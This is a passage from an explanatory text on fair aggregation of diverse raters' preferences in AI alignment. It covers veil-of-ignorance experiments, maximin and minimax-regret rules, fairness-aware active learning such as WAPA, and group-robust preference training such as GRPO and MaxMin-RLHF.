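Gabriel later helped test how people choose from behind a veil. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 UK residents for five online experiments. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees, some in much richer fields than others, with help from an AI assistant. The participant chose one of two principles for the assistant: help the players who started out worst off, or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the richer fields.

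Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while the others chose from behind a veil and learned their field afterwards. The researchers promised participants a bonus that grew with their own harvest, which gave them a reason to be selfish. The other three players were computer programs, though in four of the experiments the researchers told participants that these players were people.

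| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Odds of choosing to help the worst-off, behind the veil compared with knowing one's field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | 890 | Basic version with more people | 2.6 times as high |
| 3 | 891 | Participants harvested in a live video game | 2.2 times as high |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were programs | 4.5 times as high |
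| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | No significant difference |

The two large experiments probably give the best estimates. If half of the people who know their field choose to help the worst-off, odds 2.6 times as high mean that 72% of people behind the veil do so. The fourth experiment's result only just reached statistical significance. The researchers left out 407 people who failed a comprehension test.

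Participants behind the veil were also more likely to stick to their choice. After the harvest, the researchers gave everyone a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose now. In the second experiment, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off had gained from that principle but would be worse off under it in their new field. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept the principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and would now be worse off under that principle, about three in ten kept their choice, with or without the veil.

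Weidinger and colleagues conclude that fairness drove these choices more than fear of a bad outcome. In the first experiment, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in what participants behind the veil chose. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and political views for at most 2.5%. However, participants explained their choices afterwards, and those who had helped the disadvantaged could easily cite fairness whatever their real motive. In the fifth experiment, people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often but weren't significantly more likely to help the worst-off. That analysis had only 196 people, so it could have missed a modest effect.

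The results also support maximin less strongly than they seem to, because participants had only two options. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes an older experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, who gave 34 groups of five students four principles for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average subject to a guaranteed minimum, or maximise the average subject to a limit on inequality. Weidinger and colleagues note that Frohlich and his co-authors found support for combining a minimum with maximisation.

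Suppose a developer with users split 80/10/10 requires at least 40 points for every group and then maximises the average. It rejects P and releases Q. With a minimum of 50, it releases R, but it would switch to T if T were available. That switch avoids Harsanyi's objection, though somebody still has to set the minimum.

Participants in Weidinger and colleagues' experiments chose a principle for an assistant that collected trees, and every player was supposed to want more trees. They did not choose raters or judge a chatbot's answers. Groups of raters, however, may want different things from the same answer, so agreeing to help the worst-off doesn't settle whose judgement of a blunt reply should count.

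In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers say they hope to see the experiment repeated with other uses of AI and across a wide range of regions and cultures. No direct replication seems to have appeared. Bruno (2023) studied moral judgements about driverless cars in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, and *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* adapts Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment to AI agents.

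### When a rejected option changes the choice

Minimax regret has an odd property that maximin and the averages lack. Suppose a colleague proposes policy S, which scores 10 with A, 10 with B and 90 with C.

| Policy | A's regret | B's regret | C's regret | Largest regret without S | Largest regret with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 25 | 60 | 25 | 60 |
| Q | 20 | 0 | 45 | 20 | 45 |
| R | 30 | 5 | 35 | 30 | 35 |
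| S | 80 | 55 | 0 | – | 80 |

The best score available to C has risen from 55 to 90, so C's regret under each of the other policies has risen by 35. The developer now releases R instead of Q, even though it rejected S and nobody's satisfaction with Q or R has changed.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. Critics think a choice between Q and R should depend only on Q and R. To them, someone who switches because of an unwanted third option is like a diner who changes from fish to chicken on hearing that the kitchen also has lamb. The rule is also easy to manipulate, because an employee who prefers R can get it released by adding S to the list, without persuading anyone that R is better.

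Defenders reply that S provides relevant information. Without S, C's members could get at most 55, and Q gave them 45. With S available, they could get 90, so they have a stronger complaint about getting 45. The economist Charles Manski offers a different defence, which is that a decision-maker needs to choose sensibly from the options it has, and needn't be consistent across lists of options it doesn't face.

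Manski's argument suits a doctor choosing between three licensed drugs better than a developer, which draws up its own list of options. The developer could have trained a model for C alone at any time, so S was arguably available before anyone thought of it. The developer could fix the comparison in advance by measuring each group's regret against the best model it could train for that group alone. An employee could then no longer change the result by adding a proposal, but the developer would have to train those extra models or estimate how well they would do.

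### Whether a score means the same in every group

All of these rules treat a score of 55 from C's members the same as a 55 from A's. Suppose C's members score everything 30 points lower than equally satisfied people in A and B. Their true satisfaction with P, Q and R is then 60, 75 and 85. The lowest scores for the three policies become 40, 65 and 60, so maximin favours Q instead of R. Equal weights and minimax regret give the same answer as before, because they depend only on differences between policies, which adding 30 to all of C's scores doesn't change.

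The rules' choices depend on how much satisfaction a point represents. If a point from C represented twice as much satisfaction as a point from anyone else, equal weights would favour R instead of Q. If only A's points were worth double, minimax regret would favour P.

Rawls doubts that anyone can make such comparisons between people reliably enough to base justice on them. Harsanyi replies that everybody makes them daily, for instance when deciding which friend most needs help. He says that to judge whether a menu full of fish is fair to the students in a dormitory, you have to consider whether they like fish, not whether you do. He thinks such comparisons are possible in principle because the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, though he admits that people often make mistakes when comparing. Comparing two friends is also much easier than comparing thousands of strangers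 from their scores.

Preference datasets make the comparison even harder. Maximin requires knowing which group is worst off, but a developer that fits a separate reward model to each group can't tell this from the scores, because under the Bradley-Terry model raters' choices determine only the differences between scores. The sizes of those differences can't be compared across groups either, because the model assigns smaller differences to a group whose members choose less consistently, even if they care just as much about the answers.

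The developer therefore has to ask raters something else, such as whether an answer is good enough to use. The percentage who say yes is easier to compare between groups, but it doesn't show how strongly people feel, and one group may have lower standards than another.

### Who draws up the list of groups

Equal weighting, like recruiting equal numbers from each group, depends on how the developer defines the groups, so regrouping people can change which option wins even if nobody's satisfaction changes. If the developer splits C into two groups that both give C's old scores, the averages for P, Q and R become 47.5, 56.25 and 57.5, and R wins. If it instead splits A into three, they become 68, 64 and 59, and P wins. A developer that started with two halves of C and merged them would switch from R to Q.

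Harsanyi's average avoids this problem if the developer knows how many people each group contains, because when a group is split, the chance of belonging to it is divided between the new groups. The problem remains if the developer counts groups equally because it knows nothing about their sizes.

Splitting a group into parts with identical scores makes no difference to maximin or minimax regret, since it can't change the lowest score or the largest regret. Splitting can change the result if the parts' scores differ. Suppose half of C's members give R 75 and the other half give it 35, while both halves give P 30 and Q 45. R's lowest score is then 35, so maximin favours Q.

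A developer could keep splitting groups until each contains one person, and Harsanyi describes Rawls's principle in terms of the worst-off individual. If one user gives every policy 0, maximin can't distinguish between the policies. Under Rawls's fuller version, the developer then compares the policies by how the second-worst-off person fares, and so on, but the choice could still depend on a single user who is hard to please.

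A group that is missing from the list has no scores. Suppose members of a group D would give P and Q 50 each and R only 20. With D in the table, maximin would favour Q. A developer that has never heard of D releases R and believes that every group gets at least 55.

The rule also affects which questions the developer should ask, so it helps to choose the rule before buying many ratings. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) studies how to learn the preferences of a decision-maker, such as an agency that allocates housing to homeless people in Los Angeles, from around ten comparisons. In its simulations, the best questions depended on whether the final recommendation would maximise the lowest possible utility or minimise the largest possible regret.

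The same is true in the table. Under maximin, the developer has little reason to ask A's members more about P, because C's score of 30 already rules P out. Under minimax regret, A's score for P matters, because if it were 96 instead of 90, Q's largest regret would be 26 and the developer would release P.

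## Spending a limited labelling budget across people

Vayanos and colleagues had one decision-maker to question, but a developer with many raters has to choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. Suppose 1,000 raters each judged the same 10,000 comparisons. At a minute per judgement and $28 an hour, the ten million labels would cost about $4.7 million. A developer with $28,000 can buy only 60,000 of them, so buying more labels from one rater leaves fewer to buy from the others.

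The developer could pick the 60,000 labels at random, so that each rater judges about 60 comparisons. If 10% of raters belong to group B, about 6,000 of the labels come from B. It could instead set a minimum for B, say 20,000 labels, much like the quotas on raters described earlier. Or it could use active learning, which means training a model on a first batch of labels, working out where another label would improve the model most, buying labels there, retraining and repeating.

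Stanford's *Whose?*, a chapter of an online textbook on learning from preferences, treats dividing a labelling budget as a trade-off between efficiency and representation. It suggests guaranteeing each group a minimum allocation and using active learning within each group. This approach needs more labels to reach the same overall quality. The chapter also warns against learning mostly from the people who supply the most material. In its example of an AI system that helps researchers review papers, a professor with few classes to teach writes 800 words per review, while a postdoc who works 60 hours a week writes 400. The postdoc may know just as much, but a system that learns mainly from long reviews will suit the professor, who then uses it more and supplies still more data.

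Setting a minimum for each group requires a list of groups, which a developer may not have. Many kinds of active learning don't need one. Whether they collect labels from a neglected group depends on how they measure what the system would learn from a label.

### Where uncertainty leads

The simplest form of active learning buys labels where the model is least certain. If the model predicts that a rater will prefer response 1 with probability $p$, its uncertainty is the entropy

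$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at $p=0.5$ and about 0.47 bits at $p=0.9$.

This rule can miss a minority completely. Suppose the first labels on blunt business advice came mostly from group A, and the model now predicts 0.9 for everybody, including members of B, whose true figure is 0.2. The prediction for B is wrong but confident, so the developer buys labels elsewhere. The rule can also waste money. If a community is evenly split over a joke, the correct prediction is 0.5, and the entropy stays at its maximum however many labels the developer buys.

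A method called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) deals with the second problem. It compares many versions of the model, all of which fit the labels collected so far, and scores a question by

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p_w]\big)-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p_w)\big],$$

where $p_w$ is the prediction of version $w$. If every version predicts 0.5, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. If half the versions predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the average is still 0.5 but the score is 0.53 bits, because a label would help to show which half is right. A small group often scores highly, since a few labels rule out few versions.

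Branchaud-Charron, Atighehchian and colleagues (2021), in *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?*, tested BALD on synthetic images of the letters "a" and "d" in red or blue, with one colour much rarer than the other. After 10% of the images had labels, accuracy on the two colours differed by 4.7 percentage points under random labelling and by 2.1 under BALD, although the researchers hadn't specified that colour mattered. Deliberately balancing the colours gave a gap of 2.4 points. Overall accuracy was also higher under BALD, at 94.1% compared with 88.5% under random labelling. However, people agree on which letter an image shows, so this is weak evidence about raters who disagree with each other.

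Active learning can also concentrate on the majority. Stanford's chapter points out that a model may be most uncertain about a large group with complicated preferences. *Interpretable Active Learning* (2017) calls a skew towards any group "uncertainty bias" and proposes measuring it. A developer that knows its raters' groups can easily measure it by counting how many labels it has bought from each.

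Fairness between groups can also help decide which items to label. *Fair Active Learning* (2020) selects items using a measure of fairness between groups alongside the usual measure of informativeness. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) describes a simpler method, adaptive sampling, which draws the next item from the disadvantaged group with probability $p$ and from the whole pool otherwise. If that group makes up 10% of the pool and $p$ is 0.5, it supplies 55% of the labels. *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-play* (2023) cites a proof by Abernethy and colleagues that sampling from the worst-served group can produce a model whose largest group error is as small as possible.

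In *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (2026), a study of medical images, random sampling usually gave the best accuracy but left a large gap between groups. Choosing which images to label by the model's uncertainty reduced the gap, and giving more weight to the worse-served group reduced it further. When the labels are preferences, however, a group may be badly served because its members disagree with one another. A developer that keeps buying labels from that group could spend most of its budget on a disagreement that more labels won't settle.

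### Choosing the person as well as the item

Most active learning assumes that anyone's label will do. Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, drop that assumption. Their method first picks an item and then picks one person to label it. They tried four ways of picking the person:

- at random;
- whoever has most often given the label that is rarest so far;
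- whoever has labelled texts least like this one;
- whoever's labelling record is least like those of the other people available.

The clearest results came from 990 conversations in DICES, the safety dataset described earlier, each with about 73 judgements. The researchers measured how well a small model matched the 10% of raters it matched worst. In the table, higher scores and lower distances are better. Every method except the one in the first row picked the conversations the model was least certain about.

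| Who labels each conversation | Labels saved | Score, worst-matched tenth | Distance, worst-matched tenth | Distance, all raters together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, on all conversations | – | 12.3 | 0.479 | 0.105 |
| Everyone | 0.1% | 11.7 | 0.427 | 0.110 |
| One person at random | 36.8% | 16.7 | 0.453 | 0.100 |
| Gives the rarest label | 32.7% | 15.5 | 0.450 | 0.101 |
| Has labelled the least similar texts | 38.2% | 18.4 | 0.447 | 0.098 |
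| Has the most unusual record | 30.0% | 16.9 | 0.370 | 0.142 |

Van der Meer and colleagues conclude that choosing people deliberately requires fewer labels and represents minorities better. However, most of the reduction in labels, and much of the higher score, also appears when the method picks people at random. The main advantage seems to come from collecting labels one at a time instead of having everyone judge the same conversation.

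Only the last method brought the model much closer to the worst-matched raters, but it also took the model further from the raters as a whole. It did so by exaggerating disagreement. Late in the process, the labels it had collected showed about the right amount of disagreement on only 17% of conversations, compared with 64% for labels from people picked at random.

The researchers simulated this by hiding labels that people had already given and revealing them on request. On two other datasets, of tweets and social media comments, each item had only three or four labels, so there were hardly any people to choose from and the choice made little difference. A developer needs a large and varied pool of labellers for this method to be worth using.

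### Filling the gaps with predictions

All these methods leave most of the ten million possible labels blank. A developer can fill the blanks with AI predictions of what each rater would have said. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, or WAPA. WAPA builds on work by Miranda and colleagues on which comparisons to send to people and which to a model, and adds the question of whose preferences end up with accurate labels.

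The developer starts with $N$ people, each described by a written profile, and $M$ comparisons per person. A language model, called the base model, reads each profile and predicts the probability $\hat p_{ij}$ that person $i$ prefers response 1 in comparison $j$. The developer then buys real labels for a chosen set $S$ of comparisons and trains on all $NM$ comparisons, using real labels for those in $S$ and predictions for the rest.

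Each person's utility is the accuracy of the labels that stand for them:

$$U_i(S)=1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\,:\,(i,j)\notin S}\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p_{ij}-Y_{ij})^2\big]$$

$Y_{ij}$ is 1 if the person actually prefers response 1 and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 if the person picks response 1 and 0.81 if they pick response 2. A comparison with a real label has a loss of 0. Utility has a narrower meaning here than in the previous section, because it doesn't measure whether anyone is satisfied with the model.

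The developer can't know how wrong a prediction is before it has asked. WAPA estimates this by putting the same question to several stronger language models and averaging their predictions into $\hat\mu_{ij}$. The expected benefit of a real label is then

$$s_{ij}=(\hat p_{ij}-\hat\mu_{ij})^2+\hat\mu_{ij}(1-\hat\mu_{ij}).$$

The first part is large when the base model's prediction is far from the stronger models' average, and the second when that average is near 0.5. Suppose the base model predicts 0.9 for the member of B and the stronger models average 0.2. The score is $0.49+0.16=0.65$. A comparison on which every model predicts 0.5 scores 0.25, so WAPA selects B's member first, whereas an entropy rule would select the 0.5 comparison first.

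### Choosing the next query

If the developer simply bought the labels with the highest scores, it would maximise average accuracy and might leave some people with poor labels. WAPA therefore maximises a social welfare function, which combines everyone's utility into one number:

$$J(S)=\sum_i w_i\,h_\rho\big(U_i(S)+\varepsilon\big),\qquad h_\rho(u)=\begin{cases}u^\rho/\rho & \text{if }\rho\neq 0\\ \log u & \text{if }\rho=0\end{cases}$$

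At each step it buys the label that adds most to the estimated value of $J$, which is approximately

$$w_i\times\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\times\big(\hat U_i(S)+\varepsilon\big)^{\rho-1},$$

where $\hat U_i$ is the person's estimated utility.

The priority weight $w_i$ gives more weight to people who matter especially to the application, however well the models predict their preferences. The developer of a tutoring system might give double weight to users who like the tutor to lead them with questions. The inequality parameter $\rho$, which can't exceed 1, controls how much extra weight a query gets when it goes to someone whose labels are poor. At $\rho=1$ it gets none. As $\rho$ falls, people with low utility gain priority, and if it falls far enough the method in effect follows maximin. The shift $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the formula defined when utility is zero.

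Suppose two people have equal priority weights and offer equal expected gains, but one has a utility of 0.6 and the other 0.9. With $\rho=-5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the first person's query counts

$$\left(\frac{0.9+0.5}{0.6+0.5}\right)^{6}=\left(\frac{1.4}{1.1}\right)^{6}\approx 4.25$$

times as much. The developer asks the first person, unless a query to the second promises more than 4.25 times the improvement. If the second person had double priority, the ratio would fall to about 2.1.

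After each purchase, the method raises the estimated utility of the person it asked. If the first person has ten comparisons and the label has a score of 0.46, their estimated utility rises from 0.6 to 0.646, and the ratio falls from 4.25 to about 3.3. The developer keeps asking this person until someone else's best query is worth more.

The shift affects who gets asked. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the starting ratio would have been 8.5, and with $\varepsilon=1$ it would have been 2.8.

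### How accurate the labels became

Ding and colleagues tested WAPA on two sources, Roleplay and OpinionQA. Roleplay has six collections of invented people, one each for Africa, Asia, North America, Europe and South America, and one mixed. The main results show the first four. Each collection used has 60 to 77 people, with a little over 600 comparisons each. OpinionQA has real answers to survey questions, and the researchers used 3,130 respondents from four regions of the United States, with 30 questions each. The budget covered 20% of the comparisons. They also picked a random tenth of the people as a target group, to see what happens when a developer gives some people priority.

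They compared WAPA with random choice, entropy, disagreement among the stronger models, and two published active-learning methods, APL and BAL-PM. The results for the African collection are below, with utility as a percentage. Unless otherwise noted in the row, everyone has equal weight and $\rho=1$.

| Method | Average | Lowest tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
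| APL | 82.9 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Entropy | 86.8 | 81.8 | 85.7 |
| BAL-PM | 87.0 | 83.4 | 86.4 |
| Disagreement among stronger models | 87.4 | 83.6 | 86.8 |
| WAPA | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, double weight for target group, $\rho=-5$ | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Method that can see the true labels | 96.8 | 94.6 | 97.0 |

Some of the improvement is automatic. A comparison that has a real label counts as perfectly accurate, so buying labels for a random 20% of comparisons removes about 20% of the error. WAPA removed 47% with the same number of labels. Choosing labels by entropy beat random choice on average but did no better for the lowest tenth of people, so its gains went to people who already had better labels.

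For the lowest tenth, WAPA beat the best rival by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points across the four main collections, and it also led in the other two Roleplay collections. Its lead for the lowest tenth in OpinionQA was 3.1 to 6.2 points. In the South, however, when the target group was given priority, the method based on disagreement among the stronger models did about one point better than WAPA for that group.

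Much of WAPA's lead depends on filling the gaps with predictions from a weak base model, the small Qwen3-4B. The stronger models predicted these preferences better. If the developer fills every gap in the African collection with the stronger models' average prediction and buys no labels, average utility is 85.3%, almost as high as with the base model and 20% real labels chosen at random. When every method used these better predictions to fill the gaps, WAPA's lead over the best rival on average utility shrank from about 3 points to between 0.2 and 0.6 (at $\rho=1$ with equal weights). In three of the four main collections, choosing labels by disagreement among the stronger models then gave the lowest tenth slightly higher utility than WAPA did. A developer that has already paid for the better predictions would do well to use them as labels too.

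### Who gained from the priorities

Doubling the target group's weight at $\rho=1$ raised its utility by 9 to 10 points and directed more than a third of the budget to a tenth of the people. Lowering $\rho$ to $-5$ shifted some of those queries back to other people. But with equal weights, lowering $\rho$ from 1 to $-5$ raised the utility of the lowest tenth by only 0.1 to 0.3 points in the four main collections.

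The reason is probably that the invented people were too alike. In the African collection, utility started at 0.82 on average and 0.77 in the lowest tenth. The worked example's formula gives a query to someone at 0.77 only about 25% more weight than one to someone at 0.82. Among OpinionQA's Midwestern respondents, utility started at 0.43 on average and 0.24 in the lowest tenth, and the same formula gives a query to someone at the lower figure nearly four times the weight. The parameter did seem to matter in OpinionQA, where moving to $\rho=-5$ and double weight for the target group raised the lowest tenth by roughly one to three points in all four regions. The same change lowered it in five of the six Roleplay collections.

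To test whether better labels produce a better model, Ding and colleagues used DPO to train the base model on the four main collections, with the person's profile included in the input, and measured how well it predicted preferences on new comparisons. In the African collection, utility was 83.4% after training on AI predictions alone, 85.0% with true labels alone, and 84.8% with WAPA's mixture. WAPA recovered 86% of the gap between AI predictions and true labels with 20% of the labels. Across the collections, it recovered 75–86% of the average gap, compared with 50–59% for BAL-PM and 40–49% for entropy. For the lowest tenth, WAPA recovered between 72% and 105%.

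The gaps were only 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points. With a different base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on two of the collections, the gap grew to more than 6 points and WAPA recovered 28–33% of it. WAPA still beat the four rival methods, and its absolute gain was larger, at about 2 points. The 75–86% recovery came from one small model on one kind of data, so it isn't a reliable forecast for other models or data.

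The priorities made almost no difference to the trained model. The researchers trained it on labels acquired under four combinations of priority weight and $\rho$ in two collections. For people whose comparisons were in the training data, no measure of utility varied by more than 0.13 points between the settings. At $\rho=1$, doubling the target group's weight made predictions for that group about 0.1 points worse. Choosing informative comparisons helped more than deciding whom to favour, since WAPA beat random choice and entropy by at least 0.37 points.

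A small test of written answers gave a similar result. Thirteen people ranked answers by how well each suited a given profile, without knowing which model had written which. On average they ranked the WAPA model above the models trained with random or entropy-based selection, and about equal to one trained on all the true labels. The profiles described invented people, so this doesn't show that real users would be satisfied.

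### What the optimality theorem covers

WAPA chooses labels one at a time. Ding and colleagues prove that, for any budget, the set it chooses gives at least as high an estimated welfare as any other set of the same size. Choosing one at a time doesn't guarantee this in general, because it can easily miss a better combination.

The proof begins by sorting each person's comparisons from the highest score to the lowest. Each further query to the same person then adds no more welfare than the one before, because its score is no higher and because, when $\rho$ is at most 1, an extra point of utility counts for no more once the person is better off. So if the developer compares everyone's next query and always picks the one that adds the most welfare, it ends up with the largest gains overall.

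The theorem covers only the estimated welfare, so it holds even if the stronger models' predictions are nonsense. In the table, the method with access to the true labels reached 96.8%, while WAPA reached 90.4%. The search was perfect, so that difference comes from errors in the estimates.

Errors that all the models share are the most dangerous. Suppose a person prefers response 1 with probability 0.2, but the base model and the stronger models all predict 0.8. WAPA scores the comparison at 0.16, when the true expected benefit of a label is 0.52, so the person appears well represented and drops down the queue. Lowering $\rho$ wouldn't help, because the method would still estimate their utility as high. This could easily happen to a small community that rarely appears in the text all the models were trained on.

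The method can also give priority to people who are merely undecided. If someone is equally likely to pick either response every time, perfect predictions of 0.5 still give them a utility of 0.75. With $\rho=-5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, a query to them counts about three times as much as an equally useful query to someone with a utility of 1.

The guarantee also assumes that the predictions stay fixed while the developer buys labels. Ding and colleagues describe extending it to a developer that retrains its models after each batch as an open problem. They also do not prove that the highest welfare in the labels produces the highest welfare in the trained model.

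### People whom nobody asks

Language models, not human raters, wrote the profiles and the "true" preferences in the Roleplay experiments, so the results show how well some models can predict the output of another. OpinionQA has answers from real people, but they are answers to survey questions, and the researchers didn't train a model on them. In both cases the researchers used existing data to simulate buying labels, so they didn't test what happens when raters decline questions, get tired or leave partway through. A developer that wants to rely on WAPA should first try it with real raters.

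If a developer collects ratings as evidence of what people like, an accurate AI prediction of someone's rating is nearly as useful as the rating itself. But a prediction can't replace the rating if raters have authority to decide, because predicting how someone would vote doesn't give them a vote. WAPA could give someone no queries if the models seem to predict their preferences well enough. A developer that wants everyone in the pool to have some say can reserve a minimum number of queries for each person and use WAPA to allocate the rest.

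Reserved queries picked at random also test the models' predictions. Suppose the models predict that members of a group prefer response 1 about 80% of the time, but the true figure is 20%. Ten random labels from the group would probably include about two for response 1. If the models were right, the chance of five or fewer would be only about 3%.

WAPA considers only people in the pool. The developer has to write or collect their profiles before buying any labels, and so must already know what kinds of people to include. Someone without a profile has no utility in the formula and no priority weight, so WAPA cannot select them for labelling at any value of $\rho$. Ding and colleagues found similar gains when they tested the trained models on people whose labels they had never bought, but those people came from the same invented collections, and the model received their profiles. A group that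 the profile writers never thought of would have neither real nor predicted labels, and the average for the lowest tenth would not include it.

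## Training for the worst-served group

After collecting labels, a developer has to decide how much each one counts in training. Ordinary training weights every comparison equally, so a group that supplied 10% of the comparisons accounts for about 10% of the loss, the number that training tries to lower. The model can predict that group's preferences badly with little effect on the total. Several methods adjust the weights during training so that the model improves most for whoever it serves worst. In effect, they build maximin into training, using a loss or a reward score instead of satisfaction ratings.

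### Raising a group's weight

If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, it can track how well the model fits each group. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace DPO's average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\pi \max_g L_g(\pi)$$

Here $L_g(\pi)$ is the average DPO loss of policy $\pi$ on group $g$'s comparisons. (The method's initials, GRPO, also belong to a widely used and unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm.) Each group has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The algorithm repeats three steps:

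- draw a comparison and calculate its loss under the current model;
- multiply the weight of that rater's group by $e^{\eta \times \text{loss}}$, then rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1;
- update the model on that comparison, with a larger step if the group has a larger weight.

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. The algorithm also corrects for group size, because a small group's comparisons come up less often and its weight would otherwise change too slowly.

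Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.3 and 0.9. With $\eta = 0.5$, each round multiplies the second group's weight, relative to the first's, by $e^{0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 1.35$. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would rise from 50% to 57%, 65% and 71% over three rounds. In practice, its loss should fall as its weight grows, which slows the rise. Ramesh and colleagues prove that when training changes only the model's last layer, the worst group's loss approaches the lowest achievable value, and the gap after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

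In the business-advice example, suppose the model has to make one prediction for everybody. Raising that prediction from B's figure of 0.2 towards A's 0.9 lowers A's loss and raises B's. The two losses are equal at 0.5, so worst-group training settles at 0.5 whether B supplied 20% of the raters or 2%. Ordinary training on a pool of 80% A raters and 20% B raters settles at 0.76.

But Ramesh and colleagues also include the rater's group in the prompt. The model can then learn to be blunt with A and encouraging with B, so it doesn't need one answer that suits both. This works only if the developer knows which group the user belongs to. When the prompt includes the group, the changing weights mainly shift training toward groups whose preferences are hard to learn or that have little data.

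The loss is also an imperfect measure of who is badly served. A model that predicted both groups as well as possible would still have a loss of about 0.33 on A's comparisons and 0.50 on B's, because B's members disagree more among themselves. The algorithm would keep raising B's weight even though more training could not lower B's loss. The developer could subtract the lowest achievable loss for each group, which would turn maximin into minimax regret, but would first have to estimate those losses.

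Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Gemma-2B, a small Google model. For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a random alternative as the rejected one. They used a variant of DPO with a squared loss, which is less prone to overfitting. Over five runs, group weighting lowered loss and raised accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served. Two countries started out behind, apparently because the underlying model already predicted their answers poorly, and the algorithm gave them more weight.

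The experiment protects countries as a whole but not minorities within them. If 45% of Nigerians chose one answer and 55% chose another, the training data record only the second as Nigeria's preferred answer. The researchers also say the method offers no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and their preferences are about equally hard to learn.

### What the other groups give up

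Training for the worst group can make the model worse on average, so Ramesh and colleagues propose a compromise:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\pi) + \chi \max_g L_g(\pi)$$

The developer chooses the fixed weights $\mu_g$, such as each group's share of the raters. At $\chi = 0$ this is an ordinary weighted average, and at $\chi = 1$ only the worst-served group counts.

The table applies this to the business-advice example, again with one prediction for everybody and $\mu$ set to 80% for A and 20% for B. It assumes that the model starts out equally likely to give either response and that $\beta = 1$, so it gives the blunt answer as often as it predicts people will prefer it. The last four columns show how often users get the response they would have chosen.

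| $\chi$ | Blunt answers | Members of A | Members of B | All users, if 80% are in A | All users, if 30% are in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 71% | 34% | 64% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 60% | 43% | 56% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Protecting B loses the average user 14 percentage points if the users resemble the raters, but gains them 5 if most users belong to B. The bottom row guarantees 50% whatever the mix, which tossing a coin would also achieve. In this example, every value of $\chi$ above about 0.46 gives the bottom row, so a developer that set it to 0.5 as a compromise would get full maximin. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

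### A separate reward model for each group

Unlike DPO, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses reward models, training one for each group. If nobody has recorded the groups, it first clusters the raters by their choices, using expectation-maximisation. It then trains a single policy. At each step, the algorithm scores the policy with each group's reward model and updates the policy to raise the lowest score.

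Scores from separate Bradley-Terry reward models have no common zero point, so they don't show which group is worst off. A developer could supply one by measuring each score against the average for the starting model's responses, though the size of a point could still differ between groups. Ramesh and colleagues don't need a common zero point because their loss depends only on differences between scores.

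Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result about using one reward model for everybody. They take the policy that would suit group $u$ best and the policy trained on everyone's pooled choices, and score both by $u$'s own preferences. The pooled policy falls short by at least

$$C\,\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{\beta^2},$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, and $C$ stands for constants that depend on the model and data. The term $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is, meaning how much further its preferences lie from those of a comparison group than any other group's do.

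With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them, which for the business advice is $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. If B supplies 20% of the feedback, $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ for B is $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$, which equals the distance between the pooled figure of 0.76 and B's true 0.2. For A it is $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$, so the error from pooling is four times as large for the minority as for the majority.

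For a small group, the bound depends more on how much the group differs from the others than on its size. Raising the group's share from 1% to 20% lowers the bound by only about a fifth, whereas halving its distance from the others halves the bound. So a developer can't fix the problem by recruiting a few more members of an unusual group and pooling their choices with everyone else's. The exact formula is less certain, because the proof outline squares the mismatch between reward functions, which would make the bound weaker than stated when groups differ only mildly.

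The result shows that one reward model can't represent the preferences of groups that disagree. Using several reward models doesn't remove the disagreement, because the developer still releases one policy, and that policy can't be both blunt and encouraging to the same user.

### Film reviews and simulated users

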